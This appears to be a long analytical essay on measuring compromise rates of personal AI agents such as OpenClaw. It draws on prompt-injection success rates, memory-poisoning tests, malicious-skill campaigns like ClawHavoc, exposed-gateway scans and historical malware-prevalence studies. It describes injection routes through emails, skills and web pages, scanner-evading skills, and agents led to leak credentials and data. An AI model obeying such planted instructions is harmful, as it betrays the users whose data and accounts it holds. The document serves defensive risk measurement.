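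AI developers publish success rates for more dangerous attacks in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query, which means the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI ran this test with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it had also used to train Astra, so an unfamiliar attacker might succeed more often. A success rate near zero can also mean that a test has become too easy, since *GPT-Red* (2026), which introduced the attacker, reports that OpenAI's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

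The card also gives results from Gray Swan, the company that ran the public injection competition. On a set of 1,810 attacks, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are useful for modeling an attacker who can keep trying, but they can't go straight into the formula, because s is the chance that a single attempt works. Astra's 8.5% would mean about 0.6% per attempt if every scenario were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, but 8.5% per attempt if attacks always succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the rest.

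The right s for a population also depends on which models people use. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) implies a success rate of 2.87% for attacks on GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model. If the tests were comparable, attacks on GPT-6 Sol worked about 14 times as often as attacks on Astra.

### Tests on OpenClaw itself

Tests of a model alone leave out the agent's memory, skills and tools. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) covers 12 attack scenarios on a live OpenClaw installation, using four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The attacks succeeded 24.6% of the time on average. That rose to between 64% and 74% when the researchers first poisoned one part of the agent's stored state (its capabilities, identity or knowledge).

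The higher figures assume that the poison is already in place. The estimated risk from a single malicious email is one of those figures multiplied by the chance that the email plants the poison. If that chance were 2% and the later attack worked 70% of the time, the email would succeed 1.4% of the time. Protecting the agent's files blocked 97% of the malicious changes, but it also stopped legitimate updates, so many users might turn the protection off.

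Wei and colleagues ran 120 attack scenarios in sandboxed copies of OpenClaw and found success rates from 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75% for GPT-5.1. Each attack arrived after more than 40 turns of ordinary work, through a skill, an email or a web page. Against Sonnet, 55% of skill attacks, 45% of email attacks and 20% of web page attacks succeeded. Because s varies by route, it is better to calculate n × e × s separately for each route and add the results. In Nanobot, another agent framework, email attacks on Sonnet succeeded more often than skill attacks, so rates for OpenClaw may not apply to other agents.

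These percentages are high partly because the researchers kept refining the attacks against leading models, which a spammer may not bother to do. The scoring also makes the percentages awkward to use as values of s. Wei and colleagues ran each attack three times on each model and recorded the majority result. An attack that works one time in ten would count as a failure about 97% of the time, although it would be a serious threat if thousands of people received it. Wei and colleagues also counted attacks that a user might notice, which Dziemian and colleagues mostly excluded.

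### A challenge with no successful attacks

A public challenge in 2026 had a much more reassuring result. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes inviting anyone to email his OpenClaw agent, Fiu, and try to make it reveal the contents of a secrets file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails. Some posed as administrators or invented emergencies, and several tried other languages. Fiu used Claude Opus 4.6 with a few lines of security instructions, and it never leaked the file.

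The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/6,000, or 0.05%, for the success rate, but it assumes that each email was an independent trial, and these were not. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. Irarrázaval found that when Fiu processed several emails together, an obvious attack at the start made it more suspicious of the rest, so he switched to having it process each email separately. After about 500 emails, Fiu wrote in its memory that it was probably the subject of a security exercise.

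The limit is 0.15% if we count people instead of emails, and 0.6% if we count only the first 500 emails, which came before that note. Even these limits apply only to one agent with one model and one set of instructions.

The attempts also weren't representative of what a real attacker might do. Irarrázaval had told Fiu not to reply, to save money, although it still could. Attackers therefore couldn't learn from its answers, and he thinks 20 messages back and forth would be more dangerous than 20 separate attempts. The target was also a file that he had specifically instructed Fiu to protect. An attacker who wanted an ordinary invoice or a changed calendar entry might have had an easier job.

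Wei and colleagues' tests offer some support for this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded credentials, but it failed 65% of the tests of other data theft. Sonnet is a different model from Fiu's, but the contrast shows how much a success rate can depend on what the attacker wants.

Results for Opus 4.6 vary just as widely. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for the model reports no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. An agent that faces one attack a year would have a yearly risk of about 0.05% at the limit from Irarrázaval's challenge and about 16% at the rate from the graphical interface. These estimates for the same model differ by a factor of more than 300.

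### When attackers choose their targets

Multiplying the averages of e and s can give the wrong answer even when both are accurate. In an invented example, 1,000 agents face 1,000 attacks in a year. Attacks succeed 0.5% of the time on 900 of the agents and 10% of the time on the other 100, so the average success rate is 1.45%.

| Where the 1,000 attacks go | Expected compromises |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all agents | 14.5 |
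| Only to the 100 weak agents | 100 |
| Only to the 900 strong agents | 5 |

The average e and the average s are the same in every row, so multiplying the averages gives 14.5 each time. The missing term is the covariance, which is positive when the agents that meet more attacks are also easier to compromise:

average of (e × s) = (average e × average s) + covariance of e and s

Attackers have a reason to target the most vulnerable agents, which would make the covariance positive. One injection that Forcepoint found seemed to be a widely distributed test, and Help Net Security reports that it may have been meant to find vulnerable AI systems before a more harmful attack. But attackers might also prefer rich or important people, who may have better protection. Without data on who receives the attacks, it is impossible to know whether the simple product is too high or too low.

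### When attempts are connected

The formula also assumes that each attack's chance of success is independent of earlier attempts. The Opus 4.6 results don't fit this assumption. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a 79% chance of at least one success after eight attempts and would be almost certain to succeed long before the 200th. The actual figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%, presumably because some tasks were easy to attack and attacks on others almost always failed.

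If agents differ in this way, the formula overstates the share compromised at least once, even when the average s is correct and attackers don't choose their targets. This is because later attacks tend to hit agents that are already compromised or are unlikely ever to be. The error is negligible at a yearly risk of 0.1%, but it can be large for people whose agents face many attacks.

Poisoned memory has the opposite effect. If an early attack changes an agent's stored state, later attacks become more likely to work, as they did in *Your Agent, Their Asset*. A success rate measured on freshly installed agents would then be too low for agents that have been in use for months.

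Attacks on different people are connected too. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their injections, so one effective template could reach many agents. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that someone finds wording that compromises every agent using a popular model, and that no other attack works. The average yearly risk is 1%, the same as if each agent faced a separate 1% risk. But in 99 years out of 100, a researcher would find no compromises, however many agents they studied. A year without compromises is therefore weak evidence that the long-run rate is low.

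### When defences and attacks change

Both numbers can change within the year the estimate covers. Suppose an agent spends six months using a model with a 3.77% attack success rate and six months using one with a 0.21% rate, the before and after figures in OpenAI's card. If it meets the same number of attacks in each half, the average success rate is 1.99%. Using only the newer figure would underestimate the compromise rate by a factor of more than nine. It is safer to calculate n × e × s for each period and add the results.

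A newer model is not always more resistant to attack. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI saw resistance to jailbreaks get worse in its November models and adjusted them in response. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a model to break its own rules, so this is not direct evidence about indirect injection.

Google expects injections to become more common because agents are now more valuable targets and AI tools make attacks cheaper to run. A higher success rate may also increase attack frequency, since more people will have a reason to plant injections if they work more often. A value of e from October 2025 would then be out of date.

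### When the product is a bound

The product n × e × s is an upper bound on the yearly risk if e covers every attack that reaches the agent and s is at least as high as the average success rate of those attacks. This holds even if the attempts aren't independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. Tests with refined attacks and no safeguards might give a high enough s for a particular agent, but an e based on a web crawl will be too low because the crawl doesn't cover private messages.

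To get a lower bound on the average number of compromises, the researcher would have to count only attacks known to have reached agents and multiply that count by a success rate. The rate would have to be no higher than those attacks' true success rate against agents as people actually run them.

Most estimates from the available data would be neither upper nor lower bounds. For example, combining the frequency of injections in Common Crawl (1 in 124,000 pages) with the 20% success rate for web attacks on OpenClaw with Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives a yearly risk of about 1.6% for an agent that reads 10,000 items a year. The frequency leaves out email and unknown phrasings, which makes it too low, but it also includes harmless pranks, which makes it too high. The success rate comes from carefully refined attacks, which are much better than most of the injections in the crawl. There is no way to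 tell whether these errors make 1.6% too high or too low.

Measuring both numbers on the same agents would remove much of this uncertainty. Researchers could take a random sample of the items that real agents read, look for attacks, and replay each one on a copy of the agent that received it. This would need a very large sample. If 1 item in 100,000 carried an attack, researchers would have to check about ten million items to find 100 attacks. If 1,000 replays of those attacks then produced ten successes, the relative standard error of the product would be about:

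√(1/100 + 1/10) ≈ 33%

Most of that error comes from having only ten successes, so running more replays would reduce it more than finding more attacks would, at least at first. The calculation treats the replays as independent, which is optimistic with only 100 different attacks, and it assumes that the researchers recognised every attack in the sample.

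## Counting malicious skills and exposed installations

Researchers can gather some evidence without access to anyone's agent or inbox. ClawHub is public, so they can download its skills and look for malicious ones. They can also scan the internet for OpenClaw gateways that respond to connections from outside.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

In late January 2026, attackers began uploading malicious skills to ClawHub. The security company Koi disclosed the campaign on February 1 and named it ClawHavoc. By February 5, according to Antiy's *ClawHavoc*, the registry's upload history contained at least 1,184 malicious packages from 12 publisher accounts. Two of those accounts had uploaded 90% of the packages. Accounts could publish once they were a week old, so each extra package took the attackers almost no effort.

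The skills were disguised as useful tools such as cryptocurrency trackers and video summarisers. Many came with hundreds of lines of plausible documentation, including a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to install a helper program. On a Mac, the helper was Atomic Stealer, which copies browser passwords, chat logs, cryptocurrency wallets and keys for logging in to other computers. Other skills opened a remote connection for the attacker. One, disguised as a weather assistant, stole the file containing the agent's credentials for paid AI services.

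The weather skill caused a compromise as defined earlier, because it took credentials through the agent. The helper programs are harder to classify, because a user who pastes a command into a terminal has installed ordinary malware, perhaps without the agent doing anything. Counting only thefts through the agent could leave out many of ClawHavoc's victims, so researchers should decide whether to include such infections before they start counting.

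If Antiy labelled the packages correctly, 1,184 is a lower bound on the malicious packages uploaded by that date. ClawHub had already removed most of them, so the figure is not the number available at any one time. It also doesn't measure the number of victims, because the 677 packages from the busiest account could have fooled thousands of people or nobody.

### What share of skills is malicious

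Early estimates of the malicious share varied widely. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Koi found 341 malicious skills, 335 of them apparently from one campaign. That was about 12% of the 2,857 skills Koi had checked. Unit 42 cites an estimate of about 17% from another security company, Bitdefender. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit of 2,556 skills, classified only 49 (1.9%) as likely to be malicious.

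These studies used different criteria, and the registry was changing quickly. Antiy found that attackers uploaded 386 malicious skills on January 31 alone, and ClawHub removed many soon afterwards, so counts taken a few days apart could differ greatly.

ClawHub also grew, from 33,399 skills in March 2026 to 65,175 in June, according to *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026). The 341 malicious skills Koi found would have made up only 0.5% of the June registry, so the malicious share can fall sharply even if nobody removes any of them.

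By June, ClawHub was showing results from three automated scanners. One used a language model to assess each skill, another checked the code without running it (static analysis), and the third, VirusTotal, combined results from many antivirus programs. All three had given a clear result for 61,990 skills. They disagreed on 23,702 of these, so the apparent share of malicious skills depends heavily on how many scanners must flag a skill before it is counted.

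| Rule for counting a skill | Skills flagged | Share of 61,990 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one scanner flags it | 24,148 | 39.0% |
| At least two scanners flag it | 3,804 to 8,274 | 6.1% to 13.3% |
| All three scanners flag it | 446 | 0.7% |

The middle row is a range because Xiong and Zhang don't report how many skills two or more scanners flagged, but their other numbers let us calculate bounds. The language-model scanner was the only one to flag 15,874 skills, which leaves at most 8,274 that two or more scanners flagged. It flagged 22,863 skills in total, and at most 3,185 of those can lie outside the 61,990. Subtracting the 3,185 and the 15,874 from that total leaves at least 3,804 that another scanner also flagged.

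Even the strictest rule doesn't measure how many skills are malicious, because most flags only mean "suspicious". The language-model scanner labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious, while VirusTotal labelled 4,643 suspicious and 210 malicious. Counting only VirusTotal's "malicious" labels gives a malicious share of about 0.3%.

Requiring more scanners to agree lowers the estimate without necessarily making it more accurate. Xiong and Zhang had two reviewers judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. Measured against the reviewers' decisions, the scanners' sensitivity ranged from 22% for static analysis to 61% for the language-model scanner. The reviewers would also have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged.

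These rates may not hold for the whole registry. The 180 skills came from a pool of only 276 whose current files matched an archive from March. The reviewers also flagged anything that needed a closer look, which is a broader category than malicious skills. A later section explains how to correct a count for a detector's errors. Without that correction, the number of malicious skills could be above 24,148, because the scanners miss some, or below 446, because some flagged skills may be harmless.

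Some attackers also design their skills to defeat scanners. JFrog's *Anatomy of a Deception* describes a skill with a documentation file padded to about 22 megabytes, apparently to break automated analysis. The skill had more than 5,000 downloads in less than three weeks. A scanner's sensitivity measured on ordinary malicious skills would probably overstate how often it detects skills like this one.

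Even a perfect count of malicious skills would be a poor guide to users' risk, because some skills are far more popular than others. In June, the most-downloaded 1% of skills had 21% of all downloads, while the least-downloaded half had 19%. If 1% of skills were malicious, they would account for 21% of downloads if they were the most popular ones, but about 0.4% if they were typical of the bottom half. The malicious share of downloads is therefore more useful for estimating risk than the malicious share of skills, provided the download counts are real.

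### From a download to a compromised user

Many download counts include fake downloads. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) reports that attackers inflated downloads and ratings during ClawHavoc, and that one malicious skill reached the top of its category. Fake downloads don't directly harm anyone, but they can lead real users to install a malicious skill by making it look popular.

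Two tests by security researchers show how much download counts can differ from actual use. One used the poisoned skill mentioned earlier, which had 4,000 recorded downloads. Its creator, Jamieson O'Reilly, told The Stack that the registry didn't check whether the same person was downloading repeatedly. Over about eight hours, 16 developers in seven countries ran the skill, which works out to about 250 recorded downloads for each person known to have run it.

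The second test had a much lower ratio of fake downloads to runs. In *Hijacking trust*, the security company Silverfort describes pushing a skill to first place in its category. The skill then ran 3,900 times in six days, in more than 50 cities. According to Rankiteo, Silverfort had sent over 20,000 fake download requests, or about five for each run. Some runs may have been repeats by the same users, so the number of people affected could be much smaller.

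Ordinary software also downloads skills. Anyone who copies the registry to study it or run a mirror site may add a download to every skill in it. This might help explain why the median skill in June had 515 downloads although 78% of skills had no stars or comments. ClawHub also counts installations, but Xiong and Zhang left that figure out of their analysis because it is an undercount.

A real download is still several steps away from a compromise. Some people download a skill twice, and others never use it or ignore the request to install a helper program. The theft itself can fail, for example because antivirus software blocks it. As a formula:

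compromised users = downloads × share that are real × users per real download × share who run the harmful part × share of those thefts that work

After the clean-up, Antiy found that 60 malicious skills from one account were still available. They had been downloaded 14,285 times in total. Both sets of percentages below are invented, but not implausible.

| Step | Higher guess | Lower guess |
|---|---|---|
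| Downloads that are real | 50% | 5% |
| Users per real download | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Users who run the harmful part | 60% | 20% |
| Thefts that work | 80% | 50% |
| Compromised users | about 2,700 | about 36 |

News reports sometimes skip these steps. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) covers an attack in which a tampered version of Cline, a coding tool, installed OpenClaw on people's computers without their consent. The headline refers to 4,000 compromised machines, but the text gives a figure of about 4,000 downloads.

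A registry's download count is an upper bound only on the number of people who got a malicious skill directly from that registry, and only if the counter records every download. Other victims may have got their copies elsewhere. In July 2026, a malicious skill on another registry, skills.sh, reached more than 1.7 million installations. Li, Wu and colleagues report that the hosting sites removed it within 12 hours of a warning, but copies survived on other sites and on users' machines.

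The 1.7 million installations also do not each represent a separate victim. The skill targeted developers' computers and the automated systems that build and test their software. These systems often start with a clean machine and reinstall everything for each job, so one project could account for hundreds of installations.

Stronger evidence comes from tests in which researchers observe the skill taking effect. In June 2026, the company Air Security published a skill, advertised it on Instagram and gained control of more than 26,000 agents, according to Li, Wu and colleagues. The skill's own files were harmless and passed every scanner, but they contained an instruction to read a web page. Air Security added harmful instructions to that page after the skill had passed review.

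If Air Security counted each agent once, 26,000 is a lower bound on the number of agents compromised that month. Calculating a rate would require the total number of agents that could have installed the skill. The count also depends on how hard one company tried, so it is weak evidence of how often criminals succeed. But criminals could use the same method. Air Security found that 12% of 142,836 published skills send agents to outside instructions that someone could later change.

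### Where the half-million figure comes from

*ASTELD* (Li et al.) reports that more than 500,000 OpenClaw installations were exposed to the internet in late March 2026, and that attackers could directly exploit more than 15,000 of them. The two counts come from different sources and different months.

The first number comes from an interview at a security conference. VentureBeat reports that on March 24 Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks searched Censys, a database of internet-connected machines, and said the result was "almost half a million". "More than 500,000" slightly overstates his figure.

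The second number dates from February, when the security company SecurityScorecard scanned the internet for OpenClaw's control panels. HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* reports 15,200 exploitable installations and 42,900 internet addresses with exposed panels. The first figure is 35.4% of the second, which matches the percentage in SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*. Dividing 15,000 by 500,000 would combine a February count with a March one, so the resulting 3% would be a misleading estimate of the share that was exploitable.

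Other companies had made their own counts. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* quotes one by Censys, and Enterprise Security Tech describes one by Bitsight, which measures companies' exposure to attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports a different set of results, from SecurityScorecard.

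| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Censys | More than 21,000 installations |
| January 27 to February 8 | Bitsight | More than 30,000 installations |
| February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 installations at 28,663 addresses |
| February | SecurityScorecard | 42,900 addresses |
| Mid-March | Maor, using Censys | 230,000 installations |
| March 24 | Maor, using Censys | Almost 500,000 installations |

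Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* adds a count of 24,478 servers from Shodan, another search engine for internet-connected machines. The early counts are fairly close, and OpenClaw was spreading quickly, so some of the later growth is surely real.

SecurityScorecard's running total of exposed OpenClaw instances had passed 135,000 by the time a journalist reported its February findings in *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*. New users alone are unlikely to have tripled the total that quickly, so changes in method may explain part of the increase.

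The half-million figure also looks high next to the number of users. OpenClaw had about three million monthly users in late April, which would mean one exposed installation for every six users. That is possible, since many people run OpenClaw on rented servers, but the ratio is high for a program that accepts only local connections by default on an ordinary computer.

### From an exposed installation to a compromised one

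An internet scan counts addresses or responses, which don't match users one to one. SecurityScorecard's 40,214 installations shared 28,663 addresses, so counting addresses would have missed almost a third of them. A long scan can also count an installation twice if it moves to a new address. The results can include test machines, abandoned copies, and decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. VentureBeat gives no breakdown of these groups, and a good decoy looks real to a scanner.

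An installation that responds to a connection may still require a password. Exposure can be serious, though. In the January case described earlier, MITRE reports that the researcher got full administrator access inside the container running the agent. But a scan alone can't show how many of the half-million installations a stranger could get into. Finding out would require trying to enter them, which would usually be illegal without the owner's permission.

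"Exploitable" is a narrower category, but it normally means that an installation appears to run a version with a known flaw. The published shares depend on the definition. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 63% of the installations SecurityScorecard observed were vulnerable, but attackers could run their own code on only 12,812 of the 40,214, or 32%. An attacker must still find such an installation and exploit the flaw before the owner updates it.

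SecurityScorecard also linked 549 exposed installations to earlier breaches, which SiliconANGLE took as a sign that some had already been compromised. The link is weak evidence, because a breach connected to an address may have involved another program or an earlier customer of the same hosting company. The number of linked installations later rose to more than 53,000, while the total number of exposed installations only roughly tripled. A change in how SecurityScorecard matched addresses to breaches seems a more likely explanation than about 50,000 new break-ins.

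A complete scan would give an upper bound on the number of installations that a stranger could take over by connecting directly on the day of the scan. Total compromises could be higher, because malicious skills and hidden instructions in emails can reach agents that accept no outside connections. A yearly bound would also need to include installations exposed only between scans.

A lower bound requires confirmed break-ins, and VentureBeat describes one. On February 22, someone on a criminal forum offered access to a British chief executive's computer for $25,000. The main attraction was the executive's OpenClaw agent, which had stored private conversations, account keys and details about the executive's family. The seller said the executive was still using the agent. The compromise may well have gone unnoticed at the time, but VentureBeat doesn't explain how the attacker got in, so it can't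 be attributed to exposed gateways or any other route.

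## How malware prevalence has been measured

Researchers studying ordinary malware (harmful software such as viruses and password stealers) have examined the computers where compromises happen, which the counts of malicious skills and open gateways did not involve. Malware is the closest precedent for personal agents because its victims seldom notice it, yet several teams have estimated how common it is.

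Estimates of malware prevalence on phones vary widely. *The Company You Keep* (Truong, Lagerspetz and colleagues, 2013) lists three earlier figures: 4.3%, which it derives from a press release about Android; 2.61%, from the security company Lookout; and less than 0.0009%, from *The Core of the Matter* (Lever, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013), a study of US network traffic. The highest is nearly 5,000 times the lowest. At least part of the gap comes from counting different things, since Lookout's figure was a rate of encounters, mostly with adware (software that pushes advertisements).

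### Microsoft's two rates

In 2005 Microsoft began sending out a free program, the Malicious Software Removal Tool, through its update services. Each month's version searches the computer for a set list of malware and removes what it finds, whether or not the owner suspected anything. Microsoft published the results as a rate:

computers cleaned per 1,000 = (computers cleaned ÷ computers that ran the tool) × 1,000

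*Microsoft Security Intelligence Report, Volume 15* (Batchelder, Blackbird and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which the tool runs 50,000 times in a quarter and cleans 200 computers, for a rate of 4.0 per 1,000, or 0.4%. An erratum at the front explains that the true denominator is unique computers, so a rate of 4.0 would require 50,000 computers. The difference is large because a typical computer runs the tool three times a quarter. 50,000 runs therefore come from only about 16,700 computers, and cleaning 200 of those gives a rate of 12.0 per 1,000.

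An older Microsoft figure probably has the same problem. *Antimalware Team Releases MSRT White Paper*, a company blog post, reports that the tool removed malware from 5.7 million computers between January 2005 and March 2006, and from one in every 311 that it ran on. But 5.7 million times 311 is about 1.8 billion, more than all the PCs in the world at the time, so the one-in-311 figure must count many computers repeatedly. Over 15 months, 1.8 billion is about 118 million computers a month. If the tool ran on the same computers every month, it cleaned nearly 5% of them at least once, and 1 in 311 (0.3%) is the share it cleaned in an average month.

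In 2013 Microsoft added an encounter rate, the share of computers running its real-time security software that reported encountering malware during a given period. The software had usually blocked the malware. In the first half of that year, the two rates differed by a factor of 28.

| | Encounter rate | Cleaning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Computers covered | Those with Microsoft's real-time security software whose users agreed to share data | Those that ran the removal tool, with any security software or none |
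| Malware covered | Tens of thousands of families | 203 families in June 2013 |
| Event counted | The software reports malware, usually after blocking it | The tool removes malware already on the computer |
| Average per quarter | About 17% | About 0.6% |

Dividing 0.6 by 17, which gives about 3.5%, does not reliably show how often malware gets through, because the two rates describe different computers and different malware. Only the cleaning rate includes computers without any protection, which raises it, but it omits infections by malware outside the tool's short list, which lowers it. Both rates omit malware that Microsoft had never identified.

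The tool's short list of malware families also distorts comparisons between countries. In the second quarter of 2013, the list included six of the ten families that computers in Pakistan encountered most often, but only one of the top ten in Denmark. Pakistan had one of the highest cleaning rates in the world and Denmark one of the lowest. Some of that difference was surely real, since only 60% of computers in Pakistan ran real-time security software, compared with 82% in Denmark. But the tool also covered more of the malware common in Pakistan.

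Trends can diverge too. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2012, Denmark's cleaning rate fell by 75% while its encounter rate rose slightly.

Comparisons between groups are more reliable when each group is measured the same way. Microsoft (2013) found that supported versions of Windows had fairly similar encounter rates, between 12% and 20%, but that Windows XP had six times the infection rate of Windows 8. This suggests that XP was much easier to infect. People who kept a twelve-year-old system may also have been less careful about security, so XP may not explain the whole difference.

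### When the list changes

In the last quarter of 2013, the cleaning rate jumped from 5.6 to 17.8 per 1,000, the largest quarterly rise Microsoft had ever measured. *Microsoft Security Report Shows Most Malware Infects by Deception* (Lemos, 2014) reports that the share of computers that encountered an attack barely changed. Much of the jump came from two programs, Rotbrow and Brantall, that Microsoft had added to the tool's list.

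Rotbrow was the more important of the two. It posed as protection against unwanted browser add-ons, and Microsoft had known about it since 2011 but had not seen it do anything malicious. In 2013 researchers discovered that some versions secretly installed Sefnit, a program that lets an attacker use the computer to make money. The tool began removing Rotbrow only in December, so a single monthly version sharply raised the figure for the quarter. In Martinique, which had the highest rate in the world, the tool cleaned 54.9 computers per 1,000, including 44.3 per 1,000 that had Rotbrow.

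Many of these computers had probably had Rotbrow for months or years. In a normal month, the tool mostly finds malware that has arrived since its last run, so its results are close to incidence. The first scan after a program joins the tool's list finds every copy that has built up, so its result is closer to prevalence. Suppose that 1 computer in 1,000 picks up a certain program each month and nobody removes it. If the tool first recognises the program after two years, that month's scan will find it on 24 computers per 1,000 and the next month's scan will find it on 1 per 1,000, although the infection rate has not changed.

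The new entries also changed a comparison between protected and unprotected computers. In the third quarter, computers that never ran real-time security software were 6.7 times as likely to need cleaning as those that always did, but in the fourth quarter they were only twice as likely. The ratio fell because many antivirus companies had not been blocking Rotbrow, so protected computers had it too, and not because unprotected computers had become safer.

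Until December, the removal tool mainly counted malware that antivirus programs could already stop, which made those programs look more effective than they were.

Rotbrow is also hard to classify. In 2012 it could have installed malware on the computers that had it but, as far as anyone knew, it hadn't. An agent with Air Security's test skill was in a similar position until the company changed the web page that the skill relied on.

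The Sefnit malware family shows the risk of relying on users to notice a breach. Its early versions redirected web searches. Users noticed and often sent samples to antivirus researchers, who used them to improve detection. In 2011 the redirecting component disappeared from new versions, and researchers came to believe that Sefnit was no longer very active. In mid-2013 Microsoft found a version that committed advertising fraud entirely in the background and had escaped detection for a time. Sefnit was the third most commonly encountered malware family in the world that quarter.

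### A trial with fifty laptops

A monthly scan against a list of 203 malware families will miss a lot. *A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections* (Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues, 2013) used a slower, more thorough method modelled on a medical trial. The researchers sold identical laptops to 50 people in Montreal for less than the shop price, with Trend Micro antivirus software and monitoring tools already installed. Participants earned back what they had paid by attending monthly sessions. The researchers asked them to use the laptops as they would any computer of their own.

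At each session, the researchers collected the monitoring data and looked for signs of infection that the antivirus had missed. They checked which programs started automatically, which add-ons the browser had loaded and which files had changed, then looked up anything unfamiliar in online databases.

Over four months, the antivirus detected threats on 19 of the 50 laptops (38%). The monthly checks found threats that the antivirus had missed on 10 laptops (20%). The 95% confidence interval for 10 out of 50 runs from about 10% to 34%, so even a careful examination of 50 laptops gives only a rough rate.

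HijackThis, a tool that lists the programs and add-ons that load automatically, helped to identify 18 of the 20 suspicious items that the Trend Micro product had missed. Another tool found one more. A participant reported the last one, a fake antivirus program that shut down his other applications and asked for his payment details. The researchers kept copies of the other 19 items and scanned them again with the Trend Micro product several months after the trial. It still detected none of them.

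Most of the missed threats were fairly mild. They were mainly browser toolbars and adware that people had installed without realising it, and the researchers themselves found them hard to classify. In 2013 they judged two of the 20 items to be clean, seven to be unwanted software and nine to be adware. Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues (2018), in *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks*, went back to the same trial and counted 12 items of unwanted software, seven of adware and the fake antivirus program. The infection rate depends on which of these categories count:

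| What counts as an infection | Users affected | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the antivirus missed | 10 of 50 | 20% | 10% to 34% |
| Adware and the fake antivirus program | 6 of 50 | 12% | 5% to 24% |
| Only the fake antivirus program | 1 of 50 | 2% | Under 0.1% to 11% |

The trial also gives some idea of how much users notice. When the researchers asked people with missed threats whether their laptop had behaved strangely, eight answers were yes and seven were no. Only one of the 20 threats prompted anyone to contact the researchers without being asked. People with a missed threat rated their protection at 7.1 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.8 for people without one. In such a small group, a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

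So about half of these infections had noticeable effects, but hardly any led to a report. Users would presumably notice a smaller share of infections that steal silently, since adware has to be visible to make money.

Antivirus alerts were also a poor guide to who was infected. Of the 23 people who had a threat that the antivirus blocked or missed, 19 had a blocked threat and 10 were infected by one it missed, so six had both. The other four infected people got no alert about any threat during the trial.

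The 2018 article also calculates the antivirus program's sensitivity. The program detected 95 threats and missed 20, a sensitivity of 83%, or 92% if unwanted software doesn't count as a miss. Two commercial laboratories had given Trend Micro 98% and 99% in the same period. The product therefore missed 8% to 17% of threats in ordinary use, rather than 1% or 2%. Even 83% may be too high, because the calculation leaves out any threat that both the antivirus and the monthly checks missed. Earlier sections gave reasons why laboratory attacks on agents might succeed more often than real ones, but laboratory tests can also make a defence look too strong, as the Montreal result shows.

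The researchers recruited participants around a university, and 64% were students, so the sample wasn't typical of computer users. Participants who described themselves as skilled with computers had about 5.5 times the odds of encountering malware, though the confidence interval runs from just above 1 to nearly 30. If the same is true of people who use agents, a trial of technically minded early adopters could overestimate the risk to later users.

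### Larger samples

A company with a popular product can examine far more computers than a university can, but its sample may still be unrepresentative. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues mention a 55-day study by the security company SurfRight of 107,435 people who used its online scanner. It found infections on 32% of the computers with up-to-date antivirus software and 46% of those without protection. People are more likely to run such a scan when they already suspect a problem, so these rates are probably too high. A free tool that checks whether an agent has been hacked would probably overestimate compromise rates for the same reason.

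Using data from software already on people's computers avoids much of this problem. In 2016, Lalonde Lévesque, Fernandez and colleagues used data from Microsoft's removal tool and its Windows Defender antivirus program to compare how well different antivirus products protected their real users. Their later article says the data came from millions of systems. The ranking of the products varied with users' age group, gender and socio-economic status, so no single product was best for everyone.

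Differences between users can also make two equally safe products look very different. Suppose that each year outsiders compromise the agents of 2% of heavy users and 0.2% of light users, whichever of two agents those users choose. If heavy users make up 80% of the first agent's users and 20% of the second's, the overall rates are 1.64% and 0.56%. The first agent appears about three times as dangerous, but switching to the second would not make anyone safer. A study of agents should therefore report rates for different kinds of users as well as the overall rate.

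Both sources of data in the 2016 comparison belonged to Microsoft, so malware that neither Microsoft program recognised could not count against any product, however large the comparison was.

### Matching phones against malware lists

Truong and colleagues also used an existing product, Carat, a phone app that helped people save battery power and already recorded which other apps were running. The researchers had it also record each app's signing key, a code that identifies the developer who released it. Between March and October 2013 they collected data from 55,278 Android devices and compared the apps with lists of known malware. They counted a device as infected only if an app's signing key, name and version number all matched an entry on a list.

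A list from a service called Mobile Sandbox matched 154 devices, or 0.28%. A list from the security company McAfee matched 144, or 0.26%. Only 13 devices matched both lists, so the similar rates don't confirm each other. Combining the lists gives 285 infected devices, or 0.52%. A third list, which was two years old, matched no devices.

The matching rule affected the results even more than the choice of list. Matching only the signing key raised the share of devices counted as infected to 34% with the first list and 30% with the second, because developers often use one key for many apps. For example, antivirus companies had flagged one old version of a popular flashlight app. No device in the study had that version, but 2,210 had some app signed with the same developer's key.

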